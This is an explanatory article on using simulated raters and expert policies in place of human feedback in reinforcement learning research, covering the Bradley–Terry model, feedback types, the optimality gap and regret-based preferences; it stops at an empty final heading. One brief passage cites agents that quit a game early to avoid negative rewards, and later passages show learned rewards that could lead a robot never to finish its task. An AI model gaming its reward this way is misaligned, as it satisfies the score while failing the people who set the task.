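# Simulated feedback from expert models in place of human raters in reinforcement learning research

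## Why researchers simulate human raters

A simulated rater is a program that answers questions about an agent's behaviour in place of a person. Researchers use simulated raters, also called oracles, scripted teachers or simulated users, to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which software learns a task from people's judgements instead of from a score written by an engineer. They usually test on a simulated robot or a game that already has a score. The experimenter hides this score, the ground-truth reward, from the learning agent and has a program turn it into ratings, comparisons or other feedback. Afterwards the experimenter checks how well the agent does on the hidden score. A more elaborate set-up adds expert policies, which are agents first trained on the ground-truth reward until they perform well. The feedback then comes from the experts' actions or estimates.

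*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the practice of simulating human raters into deep reinforcement learning, and it remains common. In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026), the baseline for human labelling efficiency gets its labels from a synthetic oracle instead of people. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results with a scripted teacher and adds a test with human teachers.

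### Reinforcement learning in one example

Reinforcement learning is trial-and-error learning from a numerical signal. For example, a robot has to reach its charging dock, with a rug in the way. At each step the robot is in a *state* (here, the square it stands on) and takes an *action* (a move to a neighbouring square). Its *policy* is the rule that picks the actions. After each action the environment returns a *reward*, such as +10 for reaching the dock, −4 for stepping on the rug and 0 for bare floor. From the starting square the robot can cross the rug and dock in two moves, or go round it and dock in three.

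The *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way, usually with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, crossing the rug earns −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5, and going around it earns 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, gives two reasons for discounting: people prefer a reward now to the same reward later, and an infinite sum of undiscounted rewards may not converge to a finite number.

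A *value function* V(s) gives the average return a policy collects from state s onwards. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) gives the average return for taking action a first and then following the policy. Suppose the robot picks one of the two routes at random and then walks straight to the dock. At the starting square, Q is 5 for stepping onto the rug and 8.1 for stepping around it, so V is their average, 6.55. The *advantage* of an action is A = Q − V, which is +1.55 for going round and −1.55 for the rug. These figures depend on the policy as well as the room. If the robot always goes round, V is 8.1 and stepping onto the rug has an advantage of −3.1.

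In any realistic task, nobody can work out V and Q by hand, so neural networks estimate them from experience. Many current algorithms train a policy (the "actor") and a value estimate (the "critic") together, so training an expert this way also produces an estimate of V or Q.

### From judgements to a reward model

Choosing the numbers is difficult, which the rug example doesn't show. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, where a simple hand-written reward often produces behaviour that scores well but satisfies nobody. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists known cases, including agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

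Learning from feedback replaces the hand-written reward with a learned one. In Christiano and colleagues' version, three processes run at the same time. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more of the currently predicted reward. The system shows a person pairs of short *segments* of the agent's behaviour, as clips of one or two seconds, and the person picks the better clip, declares a tie or declines to compare. The system also fits a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts reward from what the agent observes and does, to all the answers so far, and the agent trains on the new predictions. Kaufmann and colleagues call whoever answers the queries an "oracle", a term that includes human labellers, but the method doesn't require the oracle to be a person.

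Fitting the reward model requires some assumption about how answers relate to rewards. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. For two segments A and B with summed rewards R(A) and R(B), it puts the probability of preferring A at

P(A ≻ B) = exp(β·R(A)) / [exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B))]

The rater's chance of picking the option with the higher sum depends only on the difference between the sums and the rationality coefficient β. In the room with the rug, the undiscounted sums are 10 for going around the rug and 6 for crossing it. A rater with β = 1 prefers going around 98% of the time, while a rater with β = 0.1 does so only 60% of the time. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and as β increases the chance of an error approaches zero.

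Two loss functions turn feedback into training. For feedback in the form of a score v, the reward model's predictions r̂, summed over the segment, should come close to v, and training minimises the squared error over n scored segments:

L = (1/n) Σ (v − Σ r̂)²

For comparisons, training minimises the cross-entropy between the recorded answers and the probabilities P̂ that the Bradley–Terry formula yields when the predicted rewards go into it:

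L = −Σ [μ(A) log P̂(A ≻ B) + μ(B) log P̂(B ≻ A)]

Here μ(A) is 1 if the rater chose A, 0 if the rater chose B, and one half for a tie. If the rater picks the way round and the model gave that choice a probability of 98%, the pair adds about 0.02 to the loss. At 2%, it would add about 4. Comparisons don't fully determine the reward. Doubling all rewards while halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged, as does adding the same constant to the reward at every step when the segments are equally long. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalized the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training on them.

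### Kinds of feedback

People can give feedback on behaviour in more ways than choosing which of two clips they prefer. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) described five kinds of feedback in *RLHF-Blender*, which presents a software interface for collecting it. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated all five in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They count six because they split descriptive feedback into scores for descriptions and preferences between descriptions.

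| Kind | What the rater supplies | In the room with the rug | Loss used by Metz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | A score for one segment | 3 out of 10 for crossing the rug | Squared error |
| Comparative | A preference between two segments | Going round beats crossing | Cross-entropy |
| Demonstrative | An example of good behaviour | A walk round the rug to the dock | Cross-entropy, with the demonstration preferred to random behaviour |
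| Corrective | An improved version of the agent's own segment | The agent's walk, moved off the rug | Cross-entropy, with the correction preferred to the original |
| Descriptive | A judgement about features of states and actions | Rug squares are bad | Squared error for scores, cross-entropy for preferences |

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single account of such feedback. Whatever a person does, they argued, amounts to a choice from a set of options, and the person chooses approximately well by the light of one hidden reward. The probability of choosing option c is

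P(c) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set, and ψ, the "grounding function", translates an option into the robot behaviour it stands for. If the options are two segments, this is the Bradley–Terry model again. For a demonstration the options are all the walks that the person could have shown. The formula even covers switching the robot off. The person could have done nothing, which stands for the robot carrying on, and chose instead a future in which it stays where it is. That choice is evidence that carrying on would have been worse.

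Different kinds of feedback narrow down the hidden reward by different amounts. Jeon and colleagues illustrated this in a grid world with a rug. Comparing two walks that both reached the goal ruled out every reward function in which the rug is good, but gave no information about the goal. A demonstration ruled out those functions and also any in which the goal is bad or a dirty rug is good. In their experiments on choosing which kind of feedback to request, demonstrations were best early on, when the reward was still very uncertain, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning.

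The account works less well when nobody lists the options, because the learner has to guess them and a wrong guess can worsen its estimate of the reward. It also fits numerical ratings poorly. In the formalisation by Metz and colleagues, ratings of 3 and 9 for the same segment both stand for that segment, so the choice formula would make every rating equally likely. Their working method avoids this problem by requiring the segment's reward to equal its rating, which is where the squared error comes from.

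The formula is useful for simulation because an experimenter who already knows the reward can use it to generate any number of choices, with any β. A learner uses the same formula to infer the reward from choices.

### What a simulated rater offers

The most obvious advantage of simulated raters is the volume of feedback they can produce. Metz and colleagues (2025) used datasets of 10,000 segments, each up to 50 steps long, and made five for each of ten environments to reduce the effect of chance in sampling. The contractors whom Christiano and colleagues hired took three to five seconds per comparison. At that pace, one person would need between 8 and 14 hours for 10,000 comparisons and between 420 and 690 hours for all fifty datasets, not counting demonstrations or corrections. Metz and colleagues report that their generator, which runs unattended, takes about an hour per 10,000 steps.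 If "steps" here means labelled segments, a whole dataset takes about an hour. If it means single moves in the environment, a full dataset of up to 500,000 moves takes up to about fifty hours.

A program can also supply feedback that would be impractical to collect from people. *RLHF-Blender* notes that human demonstrations may be infeasible in continuous control, where an action is a set of numbers such as the forces on a robot's joints. A trained expert policy can provide these demonstrations because it outputs those numbers directly.

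Repeatability matters because human feedback varies with many factors at once. *RLHF-Blender* lists the kind of feedback, the task, the stage of training, and the rater's personality, knowledge and mental effort. If two research groups test different algorithms with different people, their results may differ because of the raters. Using the same simulated rater with fixed settings removes that difference. It also lets the experimenter control the rater's errors. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) started with a flawless simulated teacher and added one human-like failing at a time, so that any drop in performance had a single cause.

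Simulated raters base their feedback on a known reward, so researchers can compute how much of that reward an agent obtained. They can't do this with human raters, however many they hire, because they can't look up the reward people have in mind. Lee and colleagues divided the average return of an agent trained on simulated preferences by that of an agent trained directly on the ground-truth reward. A ratio of 1 means that the two agents had the same average return. Researchers can also compare a reward model's predictions with the true rewards before any agent trains on them.

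However, this right answer comes from the benchmark. A simulated rater always has a true reward function, but Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that one may not exist when people judge by subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences, as in matters of taste.

### Stand-ins, replacements and distillation

Feedback from machines serves other purposes too, and what counts as success depends on the purpose. In the research described so far, experimenters use a program in place of people to test whether a learning method works and whether it would work as well with people. The trained agent itself is of little use, since they could have trained one directly on the ground-truth reward, and have already done so where expert policies supply the feedback.

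*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of training language models with fewer human choices, using a simulated rater instead of people during the experiments. The rater was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each pair of responses, it computed two rewards, converted them into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula and drew a choice at random with that probability. The same simulator also judged the final models, because there is no built-in score for a good answer to a question. By its judgments, the researchers' algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match a standard method trained on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues deliberately chose a rater much larger than the 9-billion-parameter models being trained. They reasoned that people's choices may also be too complex for the trained model to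 represent, so results from a larger rater would be more likely to carry over to human raters.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback is a separate practice, in which a developer trains a model for release on another model's judgements. Here the judging model actually replaces human raters, so its preferences shape the product and its mistakes reach users. The developer has no hidden score that would reveal those mistakes. Metz and colleagues (2025) describe this practice as strongly related to their own work and suggest using their software to compare human and AI feedback, but their experiments do not cover it.

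Distillation aims to transfer a stronger agent's abilities to another agent by training it on the stronger agent's outputs. It succeeds if the trained agent performs like the original, and it requires no assumptions about human raters. Research that simulates human raters can use the same techniques. As a baseline, Metz and colleagues trained agents to copy the actions in their experts' demonstrations, which is the same method as distillation but serves a different purpose.

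Simulated raters also differ in where their answers come from. In the simpler design, a program adds up the ground-truth reward over a segment and converts the sum into a score or a preference. B-Pref uses this design, as do Metz and colleagues for the ratings and comparisons in their main experiments. Their descriptive feedback averages the ground-truth reward over clusters of similar states and actions. A reward function can score behavior but cannot produce it, so they used expert policies for demonstrations and corrections. As a result, the ratings follow the reward exactly while the demonstrations are only as good as the experts, and they regard this mismatch as probably the biggest limitation of their method.

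An expert model can rate behavior as well as produce it, because its value function estimates how much return a segment should have brought. A rating can then be based on the shortfall from that estimate, which Metz and colleagues call the optimality gap, instead of on the summed reward. They describe this version in an appendix but did not use it for the labels in their main experiments.

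## Rating behaviour with an expert's value function

To score a segment of behaviour from 1 to 10, a program needs a measure of how good the segment was and a rule that turns the measure into a score. Metz and colleagues worked out two measures. They used the discounted return for all the ratings in their main experiments and explored the optimality gap at length as an alternative.

### Ratings from returns

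The program first sets the rating scale using a batch of segments called the calibration set. It computes each segment's discounted return and divides the range from lowest to highest into ten bins of equal width. Segments in the top bin score 10, those in the next bin 9, and so on down to 1. If the returns run from 0 to 100, each bin is 10 wide and a return of 37 scores 4.

Metz and colleagues discounted rewards by the same factor they used to train their experts. This factor varies by task and is 0.9999 for Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, and 0.8 for the three driving tasks. Over 50 steps, a factor of 0.9999 weights all rewards almost equally. With a factor of 0.8, a reward on the thirtieth step counts only 0.15% as much as the same reward on the first, so the rating of a driving segment depends almost entirely on how it begins.

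In the published pseudocode, ratings depend only on the return. Algorithm 1 also computes the experts' average value for the first and last states of each segment, but no later line uses either number. The rating formula, ten minus the bin index, suits gaps better than returns. If bins are numbered upwards from zero, it correctly gives the smallest gap a 10, but it would also give the smallest return a 10. Both oddities are probably left over from a version that rated by gap.

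### The optimality gap

For a segment that starts in state s₀ and reaches state s_H after H steps, the optimality gap is

gap = V(s₀) − (Σ γⁱrᵢ + γᴴV(s_H))

where V is the expert's value function and the sum runs over the H rewards in the segment. V(s₀) is the return that the expert would collect on average from the start. The bracket contains what the agent actually collected, plus what the expert would collect by taking over where the agent stopped. The gap is therefore the cost, in discounted reward, of letting the agent act for H steps in the expert's place. If the episode is over at s_H, nothing remains to collect and V(s_H) is zero.

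In the room with the rug, an expert that always goes round has a value of 8.1 at the start. An agent that steps onto the rug receives −4 and is then one move from the dock, in a position where V is 10. The gap is 8.1 − (−4 + 0.9 × 10) = 3.1. The program turns gaps into ratings by sorting them into ten bins, and the smallest gaps get the highest rating.

The expression is standard in reinforcement learning. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives it, with the opposite sign, as an estimate of an action's advantage when a recorded segment ends before the episode does.

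### A maze with a single reward

The gap is most useful when rewards are rare. Suppose a maze gives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and nothing before that, with γ = 0.9 and an expert that always takes the shortest route. From a square d steps away, the reward comes on the d-th move, so V = 10 × 0.9^(d−1). The start is 8 steps from the goal, so its value is 4.783.

An agent that takes 3 steps towards the goal ends 5 steps away, where V is 6.561. Its gap is 4.783 − 0.729 × 6.561 = 0. An agent that takes 3 steps away from the goal ends 11 steps away, where V is 3.487, and its gap is 4.783 − 0.729 × 3.487 = 2.241. Neither agent has collected any reward, so no rule based on returns can distinguish them. The table adds a third agent that corrects itself after 1 wrong step. The table's last column assumes that the gaps in the calibration set run from 0 to 2.241.

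| Three steps from the start | Distance to the goal at the end | V at the end | Return | Gap | Rating by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All towards the goal | 5 | 6.561 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| One away, then two towards | 7 | 5.314 | 0 | 0.909 | 6 |
| All away from the goal | 11 | 3.487 | 0 | 2.241 | 1 |

Metz and colleagues gave two reasons for exploring the gap. One was that rewards can be rare, as in Atari games, although their main experiments include no Atari games. The other was that people may judge behaviour relative to what they expect. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) draws on this idea and models human feedback as an advantage.

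The method works only if the input to the expert's value function includes whatever makes a state good. MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, leaves the goal's position out of the state by default, so a value function can't distinguish an arm approaching the goal from one moving away. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) changed the tasks so that the state included the goal's position, which they found necessary for good labels.

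### From the gap to advantages

In the maze, the gap of 2.241 is the total cost of three bad moves, and the same holds for any segment. To show this, take a single step and compare the value before it with the reward and the value after it:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

This quantity is the *temporal-difference residual*. It is positive if the step went better than V predicted and negative if it went worse. For a segment of three steps, discount each residual by its position:

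δ₀ = r₀ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀)

γδ₁ = γr₁ + γ²V(s₂) − γV(s₁)

γ²δ₂ = γ²r₂ + γ³V(s₃) − γ²V(s₂)

When the three lines are added, γV(s₁) and γ²V(s₂) each occur once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancel. What remains is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V(s₃) − V(s₀), which is the gap with its sign reversed. The cancellation works for any number of steps and for any function V, however inaccurate:

gap = −Σ γᵗδₜ

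The link to advantages requires an accurate V. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, set out the argument. Given the state and the action, the average of rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) over everything that could happen next is the Q-value, provided V is the true value function of the expert. The average of δₜ is then Q − V, the expert's advantage A(sₜ, aₜ). In expectation, therefore,

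gap = −Σ γᵗA(sₜ, aₜ)

Nothing in the maze is random, so the equation holds exactly. The three steps that lead away from the goal have advantages of −0.909, −0.818 and −0.736. After discounting, the losses are 0.909, 0.736 and 0.596, which add up to 2.241.

### Regret, luck and negative gaps

If the expert is optimal, no action has a positive advantage, and the sum measures how far the agent fell short of the best possible behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) defines regret as this shortfall, but without discounting in its basic version. Regret is zero for an optimal segment and positive for any other.

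Metz and colleagues prove a lemma that the gap equals expected regret when the expert is optimal and the task has a fixed length. Their proof uses a definition of regret that counts only the rewards inside the segment. By that definition, all three agents in the maze have zero regret, because no agent can reach the goal in three steps. The equality does hold for the definition by Knox and colleagues, which also accounts for where the agent ends up. It doesn't require a fixed length either, as long as discounting keeps the values finite.

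In a task with chance events, a single segment's gap mixes regret with luck. Knox and colleagues mention buying a lottery ticket as a poor decision that can turn out well. If a ticket costs 2 and pays 100 one time in a hundred, buying it loses 1 on average. An optimal expert doesn't buy, so its value is 0. A buyer who loses has a gap of 2, and a buyer who wins has a gap of −98. The average gap is 1, which equals the regret, but neither buyer's own gap does, and a program that rates by gap would give the winner an excellent score. Knox and colleagues remove the luck by using V − Q for each step in place of the observed outcome. This requires Q-values, which only some training algorithms supply.

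A negative gap can also mean that the agent did better than the expert. Suppose the expert in the room with the rug always crosses it, so its value at the start is 5. An agent that steps round the rug gets no reward for that move but reaches a square from which the expert would collect 9. The gap is 5 − 0.9 × 9 = −3.1. Metz and colleagues see the high scores given to such segments as an advantage of the method, since their experts are good but not optimal.

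Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, used the same quantity, written with costs instead of rewards, to train agents that surpass an imperfect expert. They show that if V is off by ε, an agent that minimises this quantity one step at a time can fall short of the optimum by an amount of order ε·γ/(1 − γ). Minimising it over k steps reduces the bound to order ε·γᵏ/(1 − γᵏ). With γ = 0.9 and constant factors ignored, the bound drops from 9ε for one step to 2.7ε for three.

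### Errors in the value function

An expert's value function is a neural network's estimate. If the estimate is too high by e(s₀) at the start of a segment and by e(s_H) at the end, the gap is too large by e(s₀) − γᴴe(s_H). Longer segments shrink the error from the end state but not the error from the start state.

Errors in the expert's estimate of the starting state's value are a worse problem for ratings than for the formula's original purpose. Schulman and colleagues used the formula to decide which actions an agent should take more often, and pointed out that the starting value doesn't bias that decision, since it is the same for every action. Ratings, however, compare segments with different starting states. If the expert overestimates the value of one starting state and underestimates that of another, equally good behaviour gets a lower score from the overestimated state.

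A reward model that fitted every gap exactly would avoid most of this trouble. The residual δ is the ground-truth reward plus γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), and adding such a term is called *reward shaping*. Schulman et al. and Sun et al. both cite a 1999 proof that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever function replaces V. With an exact fit, even a poor value function would therefore lead a learner to the right behaviour, at least in the long run. In practice this guarantee holds only partially, because ten coarse scores don't allow an exact fit and the reward model in Metz et al. sums its predictions without discounting.

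### Tasks that never finish

Six of the ten environments in the main experiments are simulated robots that run, hop or swim. There the gap brought little benefit. Common training software treats these tasks as if they went on for ever, and a robot in mid-stride has much the same future whether it is at the start of a segment or at the end. Metz and colleagues often found V(s₀) and V(s_H) to be very similar or even equal, except in states of catastrophic failure. If both equal the same number V, the formula becomes

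gap = (1 − γᴴ)V − Σ γⁱrᵢ

The first term is the same for every segment of the same length, so the ranking depends on the return alone.

If an expert earns 5 per step in a robot task with γ = 0.99, its value is 500 everywhere, and the constant term for a 50-step segment is 197.5. An agent that also earns 5 per step has a discounted return of 197.5 and a gap of 0. An agent that earns 4 per step has a return of 158 and a gap of 39.5. The agents differ by 39.5 on both measures, so training an expert to compute the gap gives the experimenter no more information than the return. The gap also includes any error in the value network. If the network overestimates the value at the start by 2% and is right about the end, the gap grows by 10, about a quarter of the difference between the agents.

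Metz and colleagues report that negative gaps and discounted returns nearly coincided in the locomotion tasks, apart from some noise from imperfect value estimates, which they reduced by averaging over four experts. In principle, the two measures can still differ when a behaviour ends in failure. A robot that sprints for 49 steps and is toppling over on the fiftieth has a high return, but the expert's value at the end is low because the expert can't save the robot, so the gap is large.

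### Penalising disagreement with the expert

A simpler method is to lower the agent's rating whenever its action differs from the one the expert would have taken, without using the expert's value function. Metz and colleagues considered this and rejected it because it penalises different solutions that a human rater might recognise as good, including ones better than the expert's.

In the room with the rug, scoring an agent by its agreement with the expert penalises the better route. If the expert always crosses the rug, an agent that goes round disagrees with it on the first move and loses points. The gap for the same move is −3.1, which earns a high score. Scoring by agreement can fail even when the expert is optimal. If a maze has two equally short routes and the expert prefers the left one, turning right counts as a mistake despite having a gap of zero. Disagreement also doesn't measure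 how serious a mistake is, so a harmless detour and a step off a cliff count the same. For robots whose actions are lists of forces, two policies almost never choose identical actions, so the experimenter would have to decide how large a difference counts as disagreement.

Some methods do use feedback on whether single actions are correct. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes Advise, a method that interprets a trainer's feedback as a label of the action as right or wrong, and assumes that the trainer is correct with some fixed probability. Advise outperformed other methods on synthetic feedback, and a later study validated it with human trainers. Such labels make sense when a state has one clearly best action, but they are a poor basis for scoring 50 steps of behaviour in a task with many good solutions.

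The gap doesn't fully solve the problem of unfamiliar strategies either. If an agent reaches states that the expert never visited in training, the value network has to extrapolate. An unusual strategy gets proper credit if its rewards arrive within the segment, but if they come later, the credit depends on whether the network assigns a high value to the segment's final state.

### What the ten bins discard

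Sorting into bins loses information whichever measure the program uses. In the example with returns from 0 to 100, segments with returns of 31 and 39 both score 4, but a segment with a return of 41 scores 5.

The ratings also don't preserve the reward's zero point. Every rating is at least 1, and the reward model's predictions for a segment must add up to its rating, so even the worst segment must have a positive total. In a task where the robot receives a reward of -1 for each step until it reaches its goal, the learned reward could be positive for each step, which would encourage the robot never to reach the goal.

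Equal-width bins preserve distances between segments, apart from rounding, so a three-point difference represents about the same difference in return anywhere on the scale. This suits the squared-error loss. However, a single extreme segment can stretch the scale for all the others. If one segment in the calibration set had a return of 200 instead of 100, the bins would be 20 wide and a return of 37 would score 2 instead of 4 for the same behaviour. Metz and colleagues sampled their segments from 20 checkpoints (saved copies of four expert models at different stages of training), so the scale covers clumsy to skilled behaviour. If all the segments came from fully trained experts, the same ten scores would mark much finer differences.

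*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), a later method for learning from several kinds of feedback at once, places the boundaries at percentiles, so that each of five categories holds roughly the same number of segments. Suppose nine segments have returns of 1 to 9 and a tenth has a return of 100. With ten equal-width bins, the first nine get a score of 1 and the last gets a 10. With five percentile categories, each category holds two segments, but 9 and 100 share one. Because the categories don't preserve the distances between returns, Baur and colleagues use only the order of the ratings and fit them with a model that estimates the probability of each category. They argue that the boundaries need not be evenly spaced, because people typically don't divide a scale evenly.

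Choosing a calibration set is harder when the agent learns while the program rates it. With fixed bins, an agent that improves beyond the calibration set gets a 10 for everything, so the ratings no longer distinguish its better attempts from its worse ones. Metz and colleagues' software can update the bins as new segments come in, but a segment that scored 8 early in training may then score 5 later, and a reward model trained on both ratings learns a value between them.

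## Generating comparisons from reward or from regret

A simulated rater compares two segments by scoring each one. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the scores into the probability that the rater prefers one segment to the other. Under the reward rule, a segment's score is the sum of its ground-truth rewards, called the partial return. Under the regret rule, the segment with less regret has the better score. Metz and colleagues used the reward rule in their main experiments.

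### Two rules, two winners

The rules can disagree strongly. In this example γ = 1 and β = 1.

| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 10 | 5 |
| Reward earned | 4 | 2 |
| Value at the end | 3 | 3 |
| Regret | 10 − (4 + 3) = 3 | 5 − (2 + 3) = 0 |

Segment A earned 2 more, so a rater using the reward rule prefers it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. But the agent in A started from a position worth 10, and what it earned plus what an expert could still collect comes to only 7, a regret of 3. Segment B has zero regret, so a rater using the regret rule prefers B with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³) = 0.95.

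Knox and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two segments of a car driving near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the segment ends just before the crash, so it includes no penalty. In the other, the car is about to crash at the start but escapes with a scrape, which lowers its reward. The reward rule therefore ranks the first segment higher, even though it ends with the car about to crash.

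In a task without chance events, one equation connects the two rules. Let R be the reward earned in a segment and ΔV the value at its end minus the value at its start. Then

regret(B) − regret(A) = [R(A) − R(B)] + [ΔV(A) − ΔV(B)]

The regret rule puts the whole right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula, while the reward rule puts in only the difference in R. In the example, ΔV is −7 for A and −2 for B, a difference of −5, so the regret rule uses 2 − 5 = −3 and the reward rule uses 2.

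The two rules give the same probability whenever ΔV is the same for both segments. This is always true when the segments start in the same state and both run to the end of the episode, where the value is zero. If the ΔVs differ, the rules still pick the same winner unless the difference in ΔV favours the segment with the lower reward and is larger than the difference in reward. For the running and swimming robots discussed earlier, ΔV is usually close to zero, so experiments on them can hardly distinguish the two rules.

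### What a learner can recover from each rule

Knox and colleagues proved that a learner could always identify the optimal policies from comparisons made by regret, given an unlimited supply covering every possible pair of segments. Optimal segments have zero regret, so they rank above all others, and the actions in them make up the optimal policies.

Comparisons made by reward don't guarantee this. Knox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10. If the prize is 11, the gamble gains 0.5 on average and is the right choice. If the prize is 9, it loses 0.5 on average. In both cases, an error-free rater using the reward rule prefers winning the gamble to playing safe, and playing safe to losing, so the learner can't tell whether to gamble. Under the regret rule, the rater prefers both outcomes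 of the gamble to playing safe when the prize is 11, and prefers playing safe to both when the prize is 9.

If a rater using the reward rule makes mistakes at the rate the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, the frequency of those mistakes shows how far apart the rewards are. With enough answers, a learner could tell a prize of 11 from a prize of 9. This information is missing from an error-free simulated rater's answers, which give only the order of the rewards.

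The regret rule handles the gamble correctly only if the rater ignores its outcome. A program that compares segments by the optimality gap takes the outcome into account, as in the lottery example, so it has the same problem as the reward rule.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can teach a robot never to finish its task. Reward-based comparisons of equally long segments stay the same when the constant is added, so even the simulated rater's errors don't reveal it. Under the regret rule, the comparisons change if the constant changes which actions are optimal.

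However, a learner that assumes the regret rule must compute optimal values for every candidate reward function it considers. Knox and colleagues approximated these values from a fixed set of policies, for reward functions with only six features, and their method was still slower than learning under the reward rule. The regret rule also assumes that a rater can recognise optimal behaviour, which is less likely when the rater has little expertise.

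Knox and colleagues tested both rules on 100 randomly generated grid worlds. A program compared random three-step segments using one of the rules, and a learner that assumed the same rule learned from its answers. They counted a learned policy as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 1. The regret rule led to near-optimal policies in more of the worlds at every dataset size, with and without errors in the labels. This result shows how much a learner gains if raters follow the regret rule exactly, but testing whether they do requires data from people.

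### Which rule people follow

Knox and colleagues collected such data on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants judged the driving of a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination added 50 to the reward and hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and either ended the episode. Each move subtracted 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, coins added 1 and roadblocks subtracted 1. The researchers explained these rewards as dollar amounts and let participants practise driving, so that everyone would judge by the same known reward. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed people who did poorly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

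The regret rule predicted these preferences better. Its average cross-entropy loss was 0.57, against 0.62 for the reward rule and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively, for the answers people gave. Neither rule predicts individual answers well, although part of the loss comes from people who had no preference, because each of their answers has a loss of at least 0.69 under any rule.

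A second analysis isolated the effect of ΔV. Among pairs with the same difference in reward, people still tended to favour the segment with the better ΔV, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. The reward rule can't explain this pattern because it ignores where a segment starts and ends.

With about 18 to 90 human preferences, a learner that assumed the regret rule reached near-optimal behaviour more often than one that assumed the reward rule. With about 180 or more, both always reached it. If anything, the comparison favoured the reward rule, because the researchers had selected some of the pairs specifically to help it. Without those pairs, its learner did worse than random behaviour.

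Evidence from robot tasks is mixed. Hejna and colleagues tested Contrastive Preference Learning, a method that assumes the regret rule and trains a policy directly from comparisons without a reward model. Each dataset contained 100 or 500 human preferences about simulated hopping or walking robots. Their method scored 109 on one hopping dataset, against 89 for a method that assumes the reward rule, but on one walking dataset it scored 48 against 72. They suspect that the walking preferences don't follow regret closely, because one person labelled them using rules planned in advance. The two methods also differ in other ways, so these scores are weaker evidence than the delivery data about which rule people follow.

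### Reading regret as reward

Most learning algorithms assume the reward rule, whichever rule the raters follow. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, analyzed the case where raters follow the regret rule. The reward rule adds up the reward at each step, while the regret rule adds up the optimal policy's advantage at each step. An algorithm that fits per-step numbers to regret-based comparisons therefore learns the optimal advantage function and then uses it as if it were a reward.

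This mistake is often harmless. In the room with the rug, an optimal policy goes round the rug. Stepping onto it has an advantage of −3.1, and every move on the way round has an advantage of 0, so a robot that receives these advantages as rewards learns to go round. The same holds in any task, because the best action in each state has an advantage of exactly 0 and every worse action has a negative one. An agent can therefore collect at most 0, and only by choosing an optimal action at every step. The discount factor no longer affects which policy is best.

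The mistake can even speed up learning, because the agent is penalized for a bad move immediately instead of many steps later. Knox and colleagues trained agents in 100 grid worlds with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns Q-values from experience. The agents needed less experience when rewarded with advantages learned from 100,000 error-free comparisons than when given the ground-truth reward.

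Comparisons of equally long segments don't determine the constant added to every learned advantage, so the best action in a state may come out at +0.1 or −0.1 instead of 0. If the advantages around a loop add up to more than zero, an agent can collect reward forever by repeating the loop and never finish the task. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the agent ends the episode even in tasks where it should keep going.

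To test this explanation, Knox and colleagues compared agents that treated the learned advantages as rewards with agents that chose the action with the highest learned advantage. The two approaches performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and 73 of those differences were in the predicted direction. The differences disappeared when the researchers shifted the learned advantages so that the best action in every state had a value of exactly 0.

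They nevertheless advise against this shift, because it could change the best policy if the raters had followed the reward rule. They suggest letting segments continue past the end of an episode with extra steps that earn no reward. Training on such segments moved the best actions' values closer to 0, but not all the way.

The result also means that experimenters can't check a reward model trained on simulated regret labels simply by comparing its predictions with the ground-truth rewards, because a perfect learner would reproduce the advantages instead. In a maze with a single reward at the goal, for example, the true reward for a wrong turn is 0, while its advantage is negative. A fairer test is to measure the return of an agent trained with the model.

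### Training people to follow a rule

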